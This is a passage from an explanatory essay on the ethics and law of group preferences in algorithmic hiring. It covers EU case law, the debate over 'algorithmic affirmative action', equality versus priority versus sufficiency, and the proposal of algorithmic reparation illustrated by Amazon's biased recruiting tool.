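European Union law leaves more room for preferences. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows member states to give specific advantages to the under-represented sex at work. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 allows measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. The Court of Justice set limits in three cases about sex. It rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), but accepted priority in *Marschall* (1997) where employers also had to assess each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that favoured less qualified candidates. Where national law permits, an employer may therefore use a preference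 to choose between similar applicants, but may not simply set a higher selection rate for a group. Each provision covers either sex or race, so neither specifically addresses Black women.

These limits affect software as well as managers. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that American courts would probably treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action" and object to any numerical weight for race, whatever its purpose. *Race-Aware Algorithms* replies that developers can take race into account in many ways, and that courts should first ask whether a particular way discriminates against anyone. Adding points to Black women's scores disadvantages other applicants, but calculating Black women's selection rate separately does not.

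### Which history counts, and for how long

People who accept that past exclusion can justify a preference still have to decide whose exclusion counts and when the preference should end. The withdrawn EEOC guidance gave a partial answer. According to DLA Piper's *US federal*, measures under the guidance were expected to be temporary, narrowly tailored and designed to have little effect on other employees.

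An end date is easier to set when the aim is to make up a recorded loss. In the hiring example, Black women received 30 fewer jobs than they would have at the average rate. If another 1,000 people applied next year in the same proportions, the employer could select 80 of the 100 Black women instead of 50, then return to equal rates. This would make up the group's loss, but many of the 80 would not be women the employer had turned away, so some of the women who lost out would not be compensated.

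The five women who sued GM were known by name, so a court could have considered a remedy for them without a preference for all Black women. No such remedy is available in philosophy, because the exclusion took place across many departments and discouraged people who never applied. Any end date for a preference there would depend on a broader judgment, such as how many Black women the field would have without the obstacles. That number cannot be determined from admission rates, and universities, courts and the affected students could reasonably disagree about it.

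### Equality, priority and a sufficient minimum

Part of the disagreement is about what a fair distribution should achieve. Equality requires small gaps between groups. Priority, a view named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, regardless of what others have. Sufficiency, which Harry Frankfurt defended, holds that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level does not matter.

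The table applies them to four sets of selection rates, listed in the order white men, white women, Black men and Black women. To keep it simple, it represents priority by the lowest group's rate, which is an extreme version of the view, and sets the sufficient minimum at 40 percent:

| Selection rates | Equality: largest gap | Priority: lowest rate | Sufficiency: applicants in groups below 40% |
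|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50, 45, 20 (original) | 40 points | 20% | 100 |
| 55, 50, 45, 40 | 15 points | 40% | 0 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 20% | 1,000 |

Equality alone gives no reason to prefer either of the last two rows, which is the problem of levelling down. The second row, where the employer has moved 20 places from white men to Black women, meets the sufficiency standard despite the remaining gap of 15 points. Whether an employer meets that standard depends heavily on the minimum chosen. If the minimum were 20 percent, the original employer would meet it.

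With 500 jobs to fill, priority and equality both favour a rate of 50 percent for every group. Neither supports a higher rate for Black women as long as "worse off" refers only to selection by this employer. The result changes if the comparison covers more of people's lives. Suppose a second employer selects 40 percent of white men and 10 percent of Black women, and everyone applies to both employers. If the first selects 50 percent of each group and the decisions are independent, white men have a 70 percent chance of at least one offer and Black women have a 55 percent chance. To match white men, Black women would need a rate of 67 percent at the first employer.

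A supporter of equality could therefore defend Kong's remedy, and a supporter of priority could oppose it, depending on how much of the applicants' lives they compare. The comparison can include the effects of past exclusion, such as lower wealth or fewer job offers elsewhere. But these disadvantages would count just as much if bad luck had caused them. Someone who thinks that exclusion creates a special obligation needs a further principle, such as reparation.

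### Algorithmic reparation

*Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) argues that developers should stop aiming for fairness and instead direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived of them. In its view, fairness methods assume that society already rewards merit, so they reproduce inequality by treating everyone the same. Davis and Williams make the same case in a later book, *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026).

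The main hiring example in *Algorithmic Reparation* is a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon removed gender from the data, but the tool learned from ten years of mostly male recruitment and marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as a degree from a women's college. Amazon eventually abandoned it. A reparative version would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. It might also lower scores that reflect stereotypical signs of white masculinity. If Amazon could not do this, the paper recommends that it not use machine learning for hiring at all. In criminal justice, the same approach could mean requiring a higher risk score before a court treats a Black defendant as dangerous.

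These proposals specify the direction of an adjustment but not its size, which depends on how an analyst estimates each group's loss. In the hiring example, the additive regression would put Black women's loss at 23 jobs instead of 30, and white women's at 7 instead of zero. Separate estimates for each group are therefore at least as necessary for reparation as they are for parity.

Some theorists object to the word "reparation". In law, reparation usually requires an identifiable wrongdoer, an identifiable victim and a link between them, and cases of structural disadvantage rarely have all three. Davis and colleagues accept that the legal concept fits these cases poorly, but they see this as a reason to broaden it, because so much harm is spread across institutions. In *Redress and worldmaking*, Zhang (2023) considers the reparative approach a compelling alternative to fairness but notes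 that philosophers dispute what reparations are. Davis and colleagues also expect public resistance and legal obstacles, which have grown in the United States since they wrote.

The proposal both corrects errors and compensates for past exclusion, and the two are easier to judge separately. If Amazon's tool marked down an equally good degree because it came from a women's college, removing the penalty would correct an error, and a supporter of equal treatment should want that too. The same is true of lowering a risk score that is too high because police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. Raising an applicant's score above what her record supports, even after such errors are corrected, is compensation. Only compensation requires the employer to decide what it owes the group for past exclusion and which current applicants should lose out as a result.
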